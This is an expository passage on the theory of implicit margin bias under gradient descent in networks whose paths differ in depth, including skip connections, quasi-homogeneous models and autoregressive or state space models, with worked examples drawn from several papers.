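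Low rank can also help a classifier generalize. In *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) prove bounds for linear classifiers where the number of examples needed grows roughly as (K + D) times the rank of B, where D is the number of inputs. For ten classes, 784 inputs and rank two, this product is about 1,600, while B has 7,840 entries. The bound is useful only if a matrix of such low rank separates the classes with an adequate margin. With one-hot inputs, which share no structure between classes, lowering the rank reduces the margin. If several classes depend on the same few combinations of inputs, a low-rank matrix may lose little margin.

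## Networks whose paths differ in depth

The margin theorems for deep networks rely on homogeneity, which a network loses if its paths contain different numbers of weights. Skip connections have this effect, and so does an intercept added after the first layer, because its path starts partway through the network. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step of a sequence, so it multiplies early inputs by more weights than late ones. The output can remain linear in the input in all of these cases.

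### A weaker feature on a longer path

Take the training point x = (1, 2) with label +1, the exponential loss, and a network with β₁ = uv and β₂ = w. The first feature passes through two weights and the second through one. If u and v start equal and positive, they stay equal, and gradient flow gives

dβ₁/dt = 2β₁e^(−m) and dβ₂/dt = 2e^(−m), where m = β₁ + 2β₂.

Dividing one equation by the other gives dβ₁/dβ₂ = β₁, so

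β₁ = β₁(0) exp(β₂ − β₂(0)).

Both entries go to infinity, but β₂ grows only like the logarithm of β₁, so the mixed network's direction tends to (1, 0), even though the second feature is twice as large as the first. The direction would tend to (1, 2)/√5 for a single layer and to (0, 1) for a two-layer diagonal network.

This happens because u and v are each a factor in the other's gradient, so β₁ grows in proportion to its own size. The growth rate of β₂ has no such factor. Making the second feature much stronger does not change the limit. For x = (1, a), the exponent becomes 2(β₂ − β₂(0))/a, so β₁ still outgrows β₂ for every positive a.

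It may take a very long time to do so. The table follows training from u = v = 0.1 and w = 0.

| Margin | Loss | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 82 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 977 | 11.5 |

At a loss of 5 × 10⁻⁵, β₂ is still almost five times as large as β₁. With x = (1, 100), the two entries would not become equal until the margin reached about 55,000.

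The limit is the same for almost all starting points, including those with u ≠ v. The exception is u = −v, where β₁ shrinks to zero and the direction tends to (0, 1).

### The solution depends on the margin demanded

The smallest sum of squared weights that produces β in this network is

R(β) = 2|β₁| + β₂².

Minimising it subject to β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ γ gives (0, γ/2) for γ up to 4, and (γ − 4, 2) for larger γ. The solution is (0, 0.5) for γ = 1, (6, 2) for γ = 10 and (96, 2) for γ = 100. If all paths had the same depth, changing γ would only rescale the solution. Here an extra unit of margin adds 2 to the objective through the long path and β₂ through the short one, so the long path adds less once β₂ reaches 2.

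Nacson, Gunasekar and colleagues (2019), in *Lexicographic and Depth-Sensitive Margins in Homogeneous and Non-Homogeneous Deep Models*, prove a general version of this result for a sum of homogeneous parts with different degrees and separate weights. They minimize the exponential loss at each fixed norm of the weights, then let the norm go to infinity, and call the resulting sequence of optima the constrained path. They assume that, as the norm grows, the minimum loss strictly decreases to zero and the largest achievable margin grows without bound.

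A part of degree k needs weights with a squared norm of order γ^(2/k) to contribute a margin of order γ. For large γ, the part with the smallest k therefore dominates the total squared norm. After rescaling, the constrained path minimises the norm of the shallowest part alone, subject to a margin of 1. If the deeper parts can fit the data alone, the shallowest part's share of the output tends to zero. Nacson and colleagues conjecture that the same then happens to the next shallowest unnecessary part, and so on. They find the result surprising because deeper networks are usually harder to train.

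Losing a shallow path does not always change the classifier. One example is a fully connected network with a direct connection, W₂W₁x + Vx, and one output. Rotating the inputs does not change the squared parameter norm that either path needs, so the smallest total for a given β depends only on ‖β‖. The optimum therefore has the ℓ2 max-margin direction for every γ. Only the split between the paths changes, with V supplying all of β up to norm 1 and W₂W₁ supplying the rest.

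When the shallow part is necessary, the choice of depths can remove the margin problem's penalty on the intercept. Nacson and colleagues do this by writing the intercept as b², which has degree 2, while the other weights keep degree 1. For the inputs (−4, 0) with label +1 and (−6, −1) with label −1, the solution with a penalised intercept has weights (0, 2) and intercept 1, and both points lie 0.5 from the boundary. With intercept b², the limit has weights (0.8, 0.4) and intercept 4.2, and both points lie 1.12 from the boundary, the largest distance possible.

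### Constrained optima and trained weights

Training does not necessarily pass through the optimum at each norm. In the first example, β₂ stays at 2 in the margin problem once γ exceeds 4 but keeps growing under gradient flow, although the two still agree in direction.

They can also differ in direction, even in a homogeneous network. Nacson and colleagues prove that when several weight directions share the largest margin, the constrained path approaches a lexicographic max-margin solution. Among the directions that maximize the smallest margin, this solution has the largest second-smallest margin, with ties broken by the third-smallest, and so on.

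For a two-layer diagonal network and the signed points (1, 1) and (3, 1), every non-negative β with β₁ + β₂ = 1 has the largest ℓ1 margin. Among these, (1, 0) gives the second point the largest margin, so the constrained path has that direction. Gradient flow from β = (1, 1) with equal layers does not follow this path. The ratio β₁/β₂ never exceeds 1.11, because the second point's weight in the gradient soon becomes too small to turn β any further.

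Nacson and colleagues' theorems about gradient descent itself cover only homogeneous models. They assume that the loss tends to zero and that the weights and the relative losses of the examples converge. In 2022 Vardi still wrote that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks was not well understood. Two later theorems extend Lyu and Li's smoothed-margin argument to complementary cases.

In *The Asymmetric Maximum Margin Bias of Quasi-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kunin, Yamamura and colleagues (2022) scale different weights at different rates. In the first example, multiplying w by c and both u and v by √c multiplies the output by c. They prove that gradient flow reaches a KKT point of the problem that minimises only the squares of the weights with the highest rate, which here is w, the weight on the shortest path. They assume that the total loss is below 1, that the suitably rescaled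 weights converge, and that no predictor can separate the data with negligible highest-rate weights. The intercept example meets the last condition, but the first example does not, because uv can classify the point without w. For such cases, they only conjecture that the unneeded weights drop out.

They also warn that penalising only some of the weights can make a classifier less robust. Suppose β₁ = u² and β₂ = w, with signed points (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 3), and the inner product of β with each point must be at least 1. Penalising only w selects the smallest β₂ that meets this requirement, which is 0.5, with β₁ = 5. This predictor puts most of its weight on a feature that barely varies, and its normalised ℓ2 margin is 0.20, compared with a maximum of 1.00.

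*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* covers the opposite case, in which the highest-degree terms alone classify every training point correctly. If the loss becomes small relative to the lower-degree terms at some time in training, the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point of the margin problem for the highest-degree terms alone. The theorem allows paths to share weights, as in W₂(I + W₁)x, a case that Nacson and colleagues had left for future work. It also covers gradient descent with any constant step size, if the loss first falls far enough for that step size.

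In the first example, the margin must exceed twice the norm of the weights. Starting from u = v = 0.1 and w = 0, this happens at a margin of about 4, and the theorem then gives the limit (1, 0). If u and v start at zero, they stay there, and the margin is always 2w. This is exactly twice the norm once w is positive, so the requirement is never met. For W₂W₁x + Vx, the highest-degree part is an ordinary two-layer network, so β still approaches the ℓ2 max-margin direction under the theorem's conditions.

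### When examples take different numbers of steps

Both theorems assume that all examples pass through the same network. Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026), in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, study models in which the depth depends on the example. A linear autoregressive model predicts the next number in a sequence as the inner product of w with the most recent numbers, appends the prediction, and repeats. The sign of the last prediction is the class. With two weights and the input (x₁, x₂), one step gives w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and two steps give

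w₁w₂x₁ + (w₁ + w₂²)x₂.

A linear state space model instead updates a hidden vector with h_i = Ah_{i−1} + Bx_i and outputs Cᵀh after the last input. The last input passes only through B and C, while the first of l inputs also passes through A a total of l − 1 times.

Katzhendler and colleagues define the effective degree of an example as the power of ‖w‖ at which its margin grows during training. An example of effective degree ν has a weight in the gradient of roughly exp(−c‖w‖^ν), for some positive c, so the examples with the lowest effective degree eventually dominate. Their theorem assumes that the loss tends to zero, that the weights converge in direction, and that every example has a whole-number effective degree, with its gradient growing at the matching rate. For gradient descent with step sizes that never increase, the limit direction is then that of a KKT point of

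minimise ‖w‖² subject to
C_n y_n⟨P_n(w), x_n⟩ ≥ 1 for the examples of lowest effective degree,
y_n⟨P_n(w), x_n⟩ ≥ 0 for all examples.

Here P_n contains only the terms of example n's predictor whose degree equals its effective degree, and C_n is a positive constant. The other examples only need to be on the correct side of the boundary.

For example, let the input (1, 2) take one step and the input (1, 0) take two, both with label +1. Their margins are w₁ + 2w₂ and w₁w₂. The limiting problem requires only the first margin to be at least 1, and its solution is (0.2, 0.4). If the second input also took one step, its margin would be w₁ and the solution would be (1, 0), so the extra step removes all of the second input's influence on the limit. But along the direction (0.2, 0.4), the two-step input has the smaller margin, and so the larger exponential weight, until both margins reach 12.5, when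 the total loss is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The bias towards short sequences may therefore appear only late in training.

The effective degree can be lower than the degree of the polynomial. Katzhendler and colleagues give a four-step example with the margin

w₁ + 2w₂w₄ + w₃² + 3w₃w₄² + w₄⁴.

Starting from zero, gradient descent changes only w₁, so the effective degree is 1 instead of 4. This violates the loss requirement of the 2025 theorem but satisfies the assumptions of the new one. The effective degree can also depend on the start when the start is not a special point such as zero. For the margin u² + v⁴ − u²v² and small enough steps, every start with u > 2 and |v| < ½ leads to degree 2, and every start with |u| < ½ and v > 2 leads to degree 4. So one cannot always write down the limiting problem before training.

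The new assumptions can fail too. In one three-step example, w₁ grows like −1.5w₂², and the margin grows like ‖w‖^(3/2). No term of the polynomial has degree 3/2, so the margin problem in the theorem is not defined.

Katzhendler and colleagues tested whether the assumptions hold in practice by training autoregressive models on ten random sequences of 100 numbers, with between one and five prediction steps. They also trained state space models on random sequences and on ten MNIST images of the digits 1 and 8, cut to 14, 21 or 28 rows and read row by row. In many runs the loss approached zero, the direction settled, and each margin grew at a whole-number degree. In the autoregressive runs they highlight, the examples of lowest effective degree had normalised margins well above zero, while the margins of higher-degree examples were concentrated at lower values, as the theorem predicts. The effective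 degree was often below the polynomial's degree, even though their estimator is biased towards high degrees.

They discarded runs that failed to fit the data or had a loss above 10⁻³, and plotted five of the remaining runs per setting, so the results do not show how often the assumptions hold. They also divided each gradient by its length to speed up training. This effectively increases the step size as the gradient shrinks, but the theorem requires step sizes that never increase.
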